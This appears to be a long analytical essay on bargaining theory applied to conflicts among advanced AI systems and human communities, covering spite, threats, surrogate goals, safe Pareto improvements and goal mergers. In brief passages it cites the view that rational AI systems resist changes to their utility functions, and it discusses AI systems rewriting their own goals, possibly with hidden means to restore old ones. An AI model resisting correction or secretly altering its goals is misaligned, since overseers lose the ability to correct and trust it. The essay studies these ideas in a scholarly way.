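Two parties with linear utility have the least room for agreement. In Powell's model of a war that destroys a fraction d of the stake, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B, where p is A's probability of winning. If they can divide the stake, A will accept any share of at least p(1 − d), and B will let A have at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), which equals p(1 − d) + d. The zone of agreement therefore has width d. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.1, it runs from 0.63 to 0.73.

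Two linear parties with completely different goals therefore have a mutually acceptable bargain whenever war would destroy anything they value, but the zone of such bargains shrinks as war becomes less destructive. The table compares this zone with the one for two parties with diminishing returns, who value a share at its square root. A has a 0.7 chance of winning in every row.

| Fraction destroyed by war | Shares for A that both accept, if both are linear | Shares for A that both accept, if both have diminishing returns |
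|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.630 to 0.730 | 0.441 to 0.919 |
| 0.01 | 0.693 to 0.703 | 0.485 to 0.911 |
| 0.001 | 0.6993 to 0.7003 | 0.490 to 0.910 |
| 0 | 0.7 only | 0.490 to 0.910 |

Diminishing returns keep the bargaining zone wide even if war destroys nothing, as in the earlier square-root example. Parties with linear utility are indifferent to risk, so they gain from settling only what war would have destroyed.

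The fraction d can be very small if the stake is very large. A war that ruined a planet would destroy a negligible part of a stake that included thousands of star systems. When d is this small, a slight disagreement about the odds is again enough to prevent a bargain. If war destroys a hundredth of the stake and the two sides' estimates of their own chances of victory add up to 1.02, no division is acceptable to both.

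In that case the two sides also lose little by fighting, only a hundredth of the stake between them. The people living on the ruined planet might lose everything, but the calculation includes their losses only if A or B cares about them.

### When peace costs more than war

These figures leave out the cost of deterrence in peacetime. Powell pointed out that two armed sides have to keep paying it, and that a war that eliminated one of them would end the expense.

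Suppose guarding a division of the stake forever would consume a fraction g of it. A share x is then worth x(1 − g) to A, and the remainder is worth (1 − x)(1 − g) to B. Together they get 1 − g from an armed peace and expect 1 − d from a decisive war, where d is the fraction they expect to lose by fighting. If g is greater than d, armed peace leaves them less to divide than they expect from war, so no division can satisfy both.

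With p at 0.7 and d at 0.1, an armed peace that uses up 0.05 of the total still allows a bargain, because A needs a share of at least 0.663 and B can concede up to 0.716. If the armed peace uses up 0.15, no bargain is possible, because A needs at least 0.741 and B needs at least 0.318, which add up to more than the whole.

Patient parties have more reason to fight a war that would end the need for guards. Suppose a war would stop all production for five years and then leave the winner with everything intact and no enemy to guard against. A party that values each year's output at 90 percent of the previous year's would lose 41 percent of the total value. At 99 percent the loss would be 4.9 percent, and at 99.9 percent it would be only 0.5 percent. Guards that use 1 percent of every year's output take 1 percent of the total value in all three cases. Two of the most patient parties would therefore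 find no guarded split that both preferred to war, while two of the less patient ones would. A party that valued every future year equally would accept a very long interruption to avoid a permanent drain on output.

All of this depends on the war being decisive. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account of war as a commitment problem doesn't specify how fighting would solve the problem. They model war as a series of battles instead of a single contest. Suppose again that d is 0.1 and g is 0.15, but that the war has only an even chance of eliminating one side. Otherwise, both survive and have to keep guarding whatever is left. Together, the two sides then expect about 0.83 from war, which is less than the 0.85 they would have under an armed peace, so there is again a division that both prefer to war.

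Even if the war would be decisive, an enforceable agreement to disarm could restore the zone, as it did for the two communities. But inspection and enforcement also use resources, and the sides could keep a bargain only if the amount used were less than d.

Whether an unarmed peace can hold without an outside enforcer is less certain. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2019), in *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo*, study two parties that dispute part of their combined output. They find that unarmed peace is possible, depending on how destructive war would be, how much of the output is secure, and how the resources are distributed at the start. Unarmed peace is probably hardest to maintain when war would destroy little, since a side that breaks the agreement risks less.

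AI systems might be able to enforce such agreements with few resources if they could inspect each other's code or build a joint successor, as Clifton suggests. But if the inspections used up much of the stake, the agreement would have the same defect as an armed peace.

### Gains over keeping one's own share

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines whether two parties with secure holdings would do better to cooperate than to each use their own share as they like. Forethought is a research organization that studies how very advanced AI could affect the long-term future.

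The essay discusses "moral trade", in which at least one party trades because it thinks the result will be better for the world. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering. Both then think the world has improved. A minority can gain a lot this way if it wants something that other people would give up little to provide. For example, people who care about the welfare of digital minds might pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds well.

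The gains are especially large when the parties want different resources. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a familiar kind of flourishing society, while a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the majority gets the Milky Way and the minority gets every other reachable galaxy, each can have close to the best future it can imagine.

Trade can nearly double what each party gets. In one example, two parties each start with half of a nearby stock of resources and half of a faraway one, and the value they get from each stock is proportional to their share of it. One party gets 100 points from the whole near stock and 1 point from the whole far stock, and the other has the reverse priorities. Each starts with 50.5 points. If they trade so that each holds all of the stock it values more, each ends up with 100.

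Now suppose each party gets 100 points from using the near stock for its own purpose and 1 from using the far stock that way, but nothing from the other's use of either. Their points add up to at most 101, so neither can gain from an exchange unless the other loses. The table also gives each party's prospects in a war for both stocks, assuming each is equally likely to win and a tenth of everything is destroyed.

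| Priorities | Each keeps half of each stock | Each party's result after the best equal exchange | Each party's average result from war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 50.5 | 100 | 45.45 |
| Identical | 50.5 | 50.5 | 45.45 |

The parties with identical priorities gain nothing from trade. Each is still about 5 points better off keeping its half than going to war.

Two parties can sometimes gain by using the same resources for both their purposes. Forethought calls two moral views "resource-compatible" if the same resources could almost fully satisfy both. For example, people who value only happiness and people who value mainly wisdom could agree to create a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. Forethought calls something that serves both views a "hybrid good".

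When two parties have equal holdings, a hybrid good benefits both only if it achieves more than half of the best possible value on each view. Suppose each party owns one galaxy and values it at 1 when it uses the galaxy entirely for its own purpose. If both devote their galaxies to a hybrid that achieves 80 percent of the best possible value on each view, each gets 1.6. If the hybrid achieves only 40 percent, each gets 0.8 and would do better alone.

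Forethought doubts that parties with different linear views who care equally about all times would usually gain much from a compromise. Each party is likely to have a very specific idea of the most efficient way to turn resources into value. A galaxy engineered to produce as much happiness as possible from each joule may have no energy left to produce wisdom. Parties could still trade if they valued different places or kinds of resource, or had different attitudes to risk. But Forethought suspects that linear views may become more common among very rich people, because they'll already have satisfied most of their other desires.

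People with similar views may have less to trade than people with dissimilar ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but pray to different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob each think worship of the other's god is worthless, so no single act of worship can satisfy both. Either may gain more from a deal with Claudia. On the island, temple-builders with rival gods would want the same building sites, whereas the wild-land community might care most about swamps where nobody could build.

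In Forethought's baseline, the holders of each view keep their resources for themselves, so Forethought can doubt trade without predicting war. Those doubts still matter for how good the peace would be. Threats matter too, because Forethought fears they could destroy much of the value that trade creates.

### Goods that everyone values a little

A later article, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, is more optimistic about linear parties if there are many of them and they share some values. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. If it exists, each of them benefits by their own standard, whoever pays for it.

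In the article's main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each could fill it with simulations of themselves or with something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Everyone's utility is linear in both goods. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good and cares almost nothing about other people's simulations. Without an agreement, all of them choose simulations. If they all switch to the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, a thousandfold gain.

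The number of people has to be larger than the ratio between the two values. If only two people made this agreement, each would give up a galaxy worth 1,000 and get two galaxies worth 1 each. Two parties with equal holdings gain by pooling them only if each values its own project less than twice as much as the shared one. Trade in hybrid goods has the opposite problem, because two equal parties can at most double their value, and a hundredfold gain would require a good that is nearly ideal according to a hundred different views at once.

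Forethought also works through a case with 10 billion people who have $10,000 each and value their own simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good. Acting separately, each spends $400 on ordinary needs and comforts and $9,600 on simulations. If they coordinate, every dollar one person contributes brings in $10 billion, so each spends $100 on ordinary needs and comforts and $9,900 on the shared good.

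Everyone has an incentive to cheat, however. In the example with a million galaxies, each person gets 1,000,000 points if everybody contributes. Someone who secretly keeps a galaxy for simulations gets 999,999 points from everyone else's contributions plus 1,000 from the simulations. Governments solve this problem by collecting taxes. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would let people solve it with voluntary contracts, but found this surprisingly difficult. A person might alter their own values to stop caring about the shared good and so avoid contributing to it.

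The article suggests that a kind of reasoning called evidential cooperation in large worlds could remove the incentive to cheat. If the universe contains huge numbers of agents who reason alike, each can treat its own choice as evidence about what the others will choose. An agent that keeps its resources for itself then has reason to expect the others to do the same. This works only for agents who accept that reasoning and believe their choices are correlated with those of many others.

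A large gain from shared goods also depends on how people respond to prices. Forethought points out that people today often seem to give a fixed share of their money to moral causes, even after learning that a donation does far more good than they thought. If people keep doing this, coordination won't lead them to spend more on shared goods.

The largest coalition would not necessarily form, either. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a unit of their own simulations at 1, a unit of benefit to the nation at 0.01 and a unit of the universal good at 0.0001. A contribution to the nation, matched by a billion fellow nationalists, is worth 10 million to this person, while a contribution to the universal good, matched by all 10 billion people, is worth only 1 million. Each nation could therefore organize itself effectively around its own project and still have the same conflict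 with every other nation.

Two parties that share no values have no moral public good to fund, though they can still divide the stake to avoid a war. But many parties whose strongest values are incompatible probably share some weaker ones. The wild-land community and the temple-builders might both want to cure a disease that kills children, and both would then count money spent on a cure as a benefit.

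### Merging two goals into one

Two AI systems, A and B, might go further than a treaty and replace themselves with a single successor that serves both their goals. A utility function scores each outcome by how much an agent wants it. If A's function is UA and B's is UB, the successor could choose the plan with the highest average value of w × UA + (1 − w) × UB, where w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much A's goal counts.

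Such a successor's choices are Pareto optimal for the two original systems, meaning that no other available plan would help one without hurting the other. If some plan were better for A and no worse for B, it would have a higher weighted sum, so the successor would choose it instead. The same holds with A and B reversed.

In the example with the near and far stocks, merging works well when the parties have opposite priorities. With equal weights, the successor gives each stock to the purpose that gets 100 points from it. It would do the same with any weight between about 0.01 and 0.99, so the parties hardly need to argue about the weight.

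The weights matter much more when two linear parties want the same matter for different purposes. Suppose w is 0.7, to reflect A's 0.7 chance of winning a war. Each unit of matter then adds 0.7 to the weighted sum if used for A's purpose and 0.3 if used for B's, so the successor uses everything for A's purpose. B would refuse to merge, because it would get nothing from the merger but could expect 0.27 from a war that destroyed a tenth of the stake. With equal weights, every division has the same weighted sum, so the successor has no reason to prefer one over another.

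The parties can avoid this by instructing the successor to reserve 0.7 of the matter for A's purpose, or by holding a lottery that uses no resources to decide whose goal it adopts. They could also have it maximize a product instead of a sum. If x is A's share, then x to the power 0.7 times (1 − x) to the power 0.3 is highest when x is 0.7. The article on moral public goods uses a similar formula, known as a Nash bargain, to model a person with one part that cares about private projects and another that cares about shared ones. If both parts have diminishing returns of the same form, the person divides their resources in a fixed ratio, however rich they become.

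Whichever formula they choose, the parties must agree on how to compare their scores. Multiplying all of A's scores by ten leaves A's preferences unchanged, but it would make the successor favor A in a weighted sum. The successor also needs a single set of forecasts, so parties that disagree about the future may disagree about its plans. And each party has to reveal what it wants, which gives it a reason to lie. A party with no interest in the near stock might pretend to care about it to get compensation for giving it up.

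Omohundro thinks rational systems will usually resist changes to their utility functions, because a system with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. But if the alternative is destruction, he expects a defeated system to accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones. The same reasoning could lead two undefeated systems to merge, if each expected merging to do more for its present goal than a war would.

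A merger could also free the resources that the two sides would use to guard against each other in an armed peace. But the handover would be dangerous, because if A surrendered its weapons before the successor was in control, B could keep its own and take everything.

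## Preferences for the other side's loss

Treaties and mergers of this kind suit parties that don't mind if the other side does well. Suppose instead that the two communities come to hate each other, so that each would give up some of its own land to make the other lose more. This preference for the other party's loss for its own sake is called spite, and a spiteful party counts the enemy's losses in war as a gain. Clifton places spite and risk-seeking among the "conflict-prone preferences", which shrink the set of settlements a party prefers to fighting.

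### How much spite closes the zone

Clifton gives no figures, but an extension of Fearon's model can provide some. In this extension, which comes from neither author, each side's score for an outcome is its own payoff minus s times the other side's. A side with s = 0.5 would give up as much as half a hectare to deprive the other of one.

If A gets a share x, its score is x − sA(1 − x). If the sides fight, A's payoff averages p − cA and B's averages 1 − p − cB, so A's score is (p − cA) − sA(1 − p − cB). Setting the two scores equal gives the smallest share that A will accept:

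p − (cA − sA × cB) / (1 + sA)

The same steps for B give the largest share that it will let A have:

p + (cB − sB × cA) / (1 + sB)

The width of the zone is the second figure minus the first, which simplifies to:

(cA + cB)(1 − sA × sB) / ((1 + sA)(1 + sB))

With no spite on either side, this is the familiar cA + cB. The table keeps p at 0.6 and both costs at 0.1.

| A's spite | B's spite | Shares for A that both accept | Width of the zone |
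|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 to 0.700 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.567 to 0.700 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.567 to 0.633 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.595 to 0.605 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.600 only | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.633 only | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | None | None |

The zone vanishes only when sA × sB reaches 1. At that point, anything that raises A's score lowers B's in proportion. If both values are 1, each side cares only about its lead over the other. Dividing the island was always a constant-sum contest, but war used to hurt both sides. Now war is constant-sum too, because each side's losses count as gains for the other. If both values were 2, a fire that destroyed a hectare on each side would raise both scores.

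Moderate spite leaves room for a bargain, but less overconfidence is then enough to prevent one. If the two sides' estimates of their own chances of victory add up to 1.07, they can still settle when neither is spiteful, but not when each has a spite level (s) of 0.5.

If only one side is spiteful, that side gets better terms. In the second row of the table, A's spite raises the minimum it will accept from 0.5 to 0.567, and B still prefers to settle. Clifton suggests that training could favor spite for a related reason, if it selects the systems that score best relative to their opponents.

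One of the formula's two exceptions is what Clifton calls pure spite, in which a party acts as though its only aim were to minimize the other's utility. If A is purely spiteful and B has no spite, A accepts nothing below 0.7 and B concedes nothing above it. At exactly 0.7 both are indifferent between peace and war, so any settlement that one strictly prefers to war leaves the other worse off than war would. Clifton thinks pure spite is unlikely on its face, as is "unforgivingness", the wish to punish an opponent indefinitely rather than accept a second-best settlement.

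The other exception arises when a spiteful side demands more than the whole stake. Suppose A's spite is 0.5, B has none, and a war would cost B 1.9 times what the island is worth to it. B would surrender the whole island to avoid war, which would give A a score of 1. But war would give A an average payoff of 0.5 and B an average payoff of −1.5, so A's score from war would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5, or 1.25, and A would attack. A would accept peace only if B handed over the island and something else worth at least a sixth as much.

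Powell's costless lottery also becomes less attractive. Replacing a war with a draw at the same odds spares A its own losses (cA), but A also gives up the satisfaction it gets from B's losses (cB). A therefore agrees only if cA is greater than sA × cB, where sA is A's spite. Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war in which A would lose 0.1 and B would lose 0.3. If A's spite is 0.5, it rejects a draw with the same 0.6 chance and accepts only a chance of at least 0.633.

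When both values of s are 1, the two scores are exactly opposed, and outsiders can't secure peace with gifts or fines. A gift to A pains B as much as it pleases A, and equal gifts to both cancel out. Fines for fighting also fail, because each side enjoys seeing the other pay. Only a shared concern outside the rivalry can make a bargain possible. Suppose smoke from the war would kill a grove that both communities love, and neither enjoys the other's grief over it. If each counts that loss as 0.02, the bargaining zone reopens to a width of 0.02. A bargain is therefore impossible only if the two enemies share no such concern that fighting would harm, and that condition is hard to meet even for people who loathe each other.

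### Worlds that each side finds worse than nothing

Some people hate what their neighbors want to create without hating the neighbors. Suppose A and B disagree about what an island should become. A loves wild nature and thinks a fully managed island would be a prison. B is horrified by wild nature, because so many animals starve or get eaten young, and wants machines to look after every creature. Each would rather the island be bare rock than become what the other wants.

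Suppose each side values bare rock at 0, its own ideal at 1, and the other side's ideal at −h. A division that gives A a share x is worth x − h(1 − x) to A. If A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the sides cA and cB, then war is worth p − h(1 − p) − cA to A. A therefore accepts any share of at least p − cA/(1 + h), and B accepts any share for A up to p + cB/(1 + h). With p at 0.6 and both costs at 0.1, both sides accept shares for A from 0.55 to 0.65 if h is 1, and from 0.59 to 0.61 if h is 9.

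Abhorrence has the same effect here as caring 1 + h times as much about the island. It narrows the bargaining zone but doesn't close it, because neither side enjoys the harm the war does to the other.

The case changes if war would turn a tenth of the island to rock. Suppose h is 3, the odds are even, and war has no other effect besides deciding the winner. An equal division is then worth 0.5 − 1.5, or −1, to each side, while war is worth −0.9. Each side needs a share of at least 0.525 to do as well as it would by fighting, so no division satisfies both.

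The two sides still have a bargain, because bare rock everywhere is worth 0 to both. A stronger side might refuse it. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, war would be worth 0.18 to A and −1.98 to B. Both would then prefer to leave 0.4 of the island as wild land and make the rest bare rock, which is worth 0.4 to A and −1.2 to B. Two parties that hate each other's ideals can therefore settle by leaving part of the stake unused, provided that they can make that part neutral and keep it that way.

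The two sides may also care about different things elsewhere. Someone who condemns wild nature because animals suffer may count suffering everywhere equally, and might give up one island in return for help reducing suffering on a larger scale. A bargain is hardest to find when both sides care only about the same small place.

### Threats

A person who threatens to cause harm isn't necessarily spiteful. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. She gains nothing from the cruelty and would rather have the resources.

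Suppose Alice would lose 1 by carrying out her threat to hurt the animals, and Bob would find this as bad as losing 50. Any payment below 50 is better for both than Alice hurting the animals, so the bargaining zone is wide. If Bob could prove that he would never pay, Alice would have no reason to threaten him, though a spiteful Alice might hurt the animals anyway.

The wide bargaining zone is little comfort to Bob, because he prefers paying to the cruelty but would rather be left alone without having to pay. As Forethought points out, whether he pays or not, he'll probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

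People and AI systems might nevertheless carry out threats that neither side wanted carried out. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before learning that their demands are incompatible. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* adds that a system might stop receiving messages so that a rival couldn't gain by committing first. If both did this, neither would learn of the other's demand before committing to its own.

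Forethought worries that even a small number of executed threats could eliminate much of the future's value. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good things, and some harms may also take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them. Suppose 99 percent of all resources go to things that are good on one of these views and 1 percent go to carrying out threats. If a unit of resources spent on harm does a hundred times as much bad as a unit spent on good things does good, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing.

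Threats could do damage even if nobody carried them out, because people with scruples might make fewer threats and lose most of their resources to extortion. Forethought also doubts that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. It says it hasn't studied the subject closely, and it assumes a rate of executed threats without estimating one. The argument shows how much is at stake if threats are common, but gives little reason to think they will be.

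### Surrogate goals

One proposed remedy is to redirect threats toward something harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld suggested the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post.

A party that expects threats gives its successor an extra goal that nobody would otherwise care about. In Clifton's example, the goal is to prevent simulated clouds. Suppose the wild-land community's AI system has this goal, and the temple-builders want to extort some land from it. Burning the forest would leave the temple-builders worse off by 1.01, and simulating clouds would leave them worse off by 1. If the system is equally likely to give in to either threat, they'll threaten to simulate clouds. If the talks then fail, they simulate clouds and the forest survives.

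According to DiGiovanni, this works only if the target is as likely to concede to the surrogate threat as to a slightly costlier threat against its original goal. The threatener then has almost no reason to change its demand. If the target took surrogate threats less seriously, the threatener would threaten the original goal instead.

A spiteful enemy wants the forest to burn. If the temple-builders valued the forest's destruction at 0.5, saving 0.01 would not persuade them to target the clouds instead. Surrogate goals therefore help against extortion but not against an enemy who hates the target's original aims.

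### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off as before, no matter how the bargaining would otherwise have gone. To adopt one, the parties don't have to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative whose judgment it trusts but whose choices it can't predict. Left to themselves, both representatives will raise armies, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. An invasion is worth 5 to the invader and −5 to the victim. If both armed countries then demand the desert, they fight.

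The countries can instead forbid both representatives to raise an army and tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as worth −3 to each, the same as war, although it is really worth 1. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one.

| What the representatives do | Payoffs by default, with armies | Real payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
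| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same figures as before, so they should make the same choices. If they play the game's symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time and they clash one time in 16. The new instructions then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Even without knowing those odds, the countries can tell that the new instructions won't leave them worse off, as long as they assume that their representatives avoid plainly inferior moves and play games with the same structure the same way.

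Now suppose each country is spiteful and subtracts s times the other's payoff from its own. War is then worth −3 + 3s to each, and the harmless clash is worth 1 − s. The clash is better only if s is less than 1. If s is 1, both outcomes are worth 0, so neither country gains from the new instructions.

If no outcome is better for both sides than fighting, no device that needs their consent can help, because agreeing to use it is itself a bargain. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) build this limit into their definitions in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, which studies computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program computes the default outcome. If that outcome is bad for both and the programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it.

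In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favorite, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Programs that renegotiate can move to the third slot. Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player prefers a program that guarantees it at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, which here is 1.

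When the two sides' utilities are exactly opposed, guaranteeing each side at least its lowest efficient payoff is worthless. No change can help one side without hurting the other, so every outcome is efficient, and each side's lowest efficient payoff is its worst possible payoff.

Some newer devices add side payments. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) consider the game of Chicken, where two players each dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. In every other case, their payoffs add up to 6. The players agree to state their choices without carrying them out, then play a safe outcome and use side payments to give each player what those choices would have earned. If both choose to dare, each ends up with −9, leaving a surplus of 24.

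They can't keep the surplus, because that would change their incentives on paper, so they sell the right to it to an outsider in advance. If the outsider thinks both players will dare one time in 36, the right is worth two-thirds of a unit. The players can split that price and each gain a third of a unit regardless of what happens.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this scheme works in nearly every game if some outsider thinks the surplus is possible and will pay for it. It fails only when the game left after removing plainly irrational moves is constant-sum and none of the outcomes removed with them has a higher total payoff. They also tested other devices on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine moves per player, and found that side payments made improvements much more common. Because they drew every payoff independently, the results are weak evidence of how often enemies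 would benefit.

Some safe improvements require only one side to act, without the other's consent. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, one robot has an incentive to steal a shared resource, so the other robot controls access tightly, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can limit it to moves other than stealing while rewarding it as though it had stolen. The second robot then has no reason to restrict access. By definition, a safe improvement must leave neither owner worse off, so if their preferences were exactly opposed, it could not make either better off.

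Even parties with plenty to gain might not adopt these devices. DiGiovanni warns that the two sides might insist on different improvements, and that a party might demand more if it expected failure to be less harmful, much as insured people may take more risks. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal.

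### Rewriting one's own goals

A party might also change its goals to get better treatment from others. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) lists three conditions that would account for most such changes: the system expects the change to serve its present goals, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goals. In the paper's standard example, a system that wants only to make paperclips might come to care about keeping promises so that others would trade with it, or to hate giving in to blackmail so that nobody would try to blackmail it.

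Changes like these can also destroy a bargain. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one agent makes itself miserable with anything less than $80, it will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. But if both agents do this, they get nothing, even though they began with a wide zone of agreement. A taste for revenge, which Omohundro suggests a system might adopt to deter attacks, carries a similar risk, because if deterrence fails, the system now wants its enemy's loss for its own sake.

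One suggestion is for a paperclip maximizer to trick its spiteful enemies. Before meeting them, it visibly changes its goals so that it hates green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, which serves its original goal. This requires nobody's consent. It isn't a settlement, because an enemy that hated the original goal would be worse off and would refuse to take part if it understood the trick.

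Merging goals can also lead an agent, in two voluntary steps, to oppose what it first wanted. Suppose the paperclip maximizer merges with a thumbtack maximizer, and both now give equal weight to the two products. A third, powerful system that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their merged goals, the extra thumbtacks may be worth the loss of every paperclip, so they agree.

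To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggest that a system could make itself unwilling to accept any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goals. But its partners would trust it less if this unwillingness made its new concern for their goals easier to erase. They would also have to worry that it had hidden a mechanism to restore its old goals, and looking for one would use resources.

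Two spiteful communities might consider removing their spite in the same way, which would restore the bargaining zone from 0.5 to 0.7. But each would judge the change by its current goals. If sA × sB is 1, then by those goals any peace that is better than war for one side is worse for the other, and at most one division leaves both indifferent, so they would have no joint reason to make the change. If sA × sB is below 1, they can already reach a bargain without it. However, people are sometimes ashamed of their hatreds and want to be rid of them, and a community that felt this way would have a reason to change that didn't depend on what its enemy gained or lost.

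## Values that treat compromise itself as a loss

A community can refuse to sign a treaty without hating the other side. Suppose the wild-land community wishes the temple-builders well but believes the forest is holy and that nobody may bargain over holy things. Its members would grieve and carry on if a storm flattened a third of the forest. But if their council signed away a third of it, they would feel they had betrayed the forest, even if they would have lost more of it in a war.

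Powell's costless lottery doesn't overcome this objection, because both sides would have to agree to hold the lottery. People who think it wrong to bargain over the forest will probably think it wrong to gamble with it. A guarantor who enforced the result wouldn't help either, because enforcement only keeps people from breaking an agreement, and these people object to making one.

### Adding a cost of consent

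A small change to Fearon's model shows how strong the objection has to be before it prevents a settlement. The change is not Fearon's own. Let kA be the loss that A suffers by agreeing to any settlement, however good its terms, and let kB be the same for B. A share x is now worth x − kA to A, while fighting is still worth p − cA. A therefore accepts any share of at least p − cA + kA, and B lets A have at most p + cB − kB. The width of the zone is:

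cA + cB − kA − kB

Each unit of the costs of consent cancels one unit of the costs of war. The table keeps p at 0.6 and both costs of war at 0.1.

| A's cost of consent | B's cost of consent | Least that A accepts | Most that B lets A have | Width of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
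| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.70 | None |

In the last row, A's objection alone empties the zone, although B would gladly sign. Spite on only one side rarely does this. The figures also hold for lotteries, so if A's cost of consent is 0.25, it would agree to a lottery only with at least a 0.75 chance of winning.

Some outcomes that neither side agrees to are still better than war for both. If a powerful neighbor imposed a division at 0.6, A would get 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it expects from fighting, and B would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. Because neither consented, neither would suffer the loss that comes with consent. Two armies can also stop shooting along a line that both governments refuse to call a border. How much such arrangements help depends on what the community counts as consent. If its members think that failing to resist is also a betrayal, an imposed peace will hurt them as much as a treaty.

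Moral objections can also widen the zone. If A's members believe that killing is a sin, their cost of war, cA, rises because it includes the moral wrong as well as the damage. A community may believe that both killing and compromise are wrong, and then its willingness to settle depends on which it would find harder to accept.

A high cost of consent gets A better terms if B still wants to settle, so A has a reason to call the forest holy whether or not its members believe it. Suppose A's cost of consent is 0.1 if it is sincere and 0 if it is bluffing, and B makes a single final offer. A will accept a share of 0.6 in either case, which leaves B with 0.4. A will accept 0.5 only if it is bluffing. If it is sincere, it will fight, and war is worth 0.3 to B. If B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A is sincere, offering 0.5 is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.44, to B. B therefore offers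 0.5, and a sincere A goes to war because B thought it was probably bluffing. This is another case of Fearon's problem of private information, but here A's private information is whether it believes the forest is holy, rather than a military secret.

### Taboo trade-offs

Psychologists call a value sacred if its holder refuses to trade it for any amount of material goods. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, add that a community treats such a value as too important even to compare with money. They call an exchange of a sacred value for a worldly one a "taboo trade-off". On their account, a parent who works out a fair price for a child has failed as a parent, even if no sale follows.

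In one of their experiments, 228 people read a story about Robert, a hospital administrator. In half the versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old named Johnny or on things such as equipment and salaries. In the rest, he had one liver for two dying boys. Robert decided either quickly or after long thought. The researchers used readers' reactions to score their outrage from 1 to 7.

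Outrage averaged 1.5 when Robert quickly chose Johnny over the money, 3.4 when he made the same choice after long thought, and 5.7 when he thought for a long time and then chose the hospital's other needs. In the story with two boys, long thought instead lowered average outrage, from 4.4 after a quick decision to 3.2 after a slow one. Tetlock and colleagues call the choice between two lives a "tragic trade-off", and readers apparently saw careful thought about it as a mark of respect.

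Part of the loss from consent may therefore come before the parties agree to anything. Suppose each community loses 0.08 just by negotiating, whether or not the talks succeed. A settlement at 0.6 would still leave each of them 0.02 better off than war. But if A expected to get only 0.55, its gain of 0.05 over fighting would be smaller than its loss from negotiating, and it would refuse to talk.

Compromise may also hurt mainly the leader who agrees to it. Readers were most willing to dismiss or punish Robert when he thought for a long time and then chose the money. In *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, the cognitive scientist Sloman describes a similar finding by the political scientist Timothy Ryan, who asked people whether the government should fund Social Security, the American public pension system, by raising taxes or cutting benefits. Those who saw this as a moral question were less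 willing to compromise and wanted to punish politicians who did. A leader who would personally gain from peace might still reject a good treaty if signing it would end his career.

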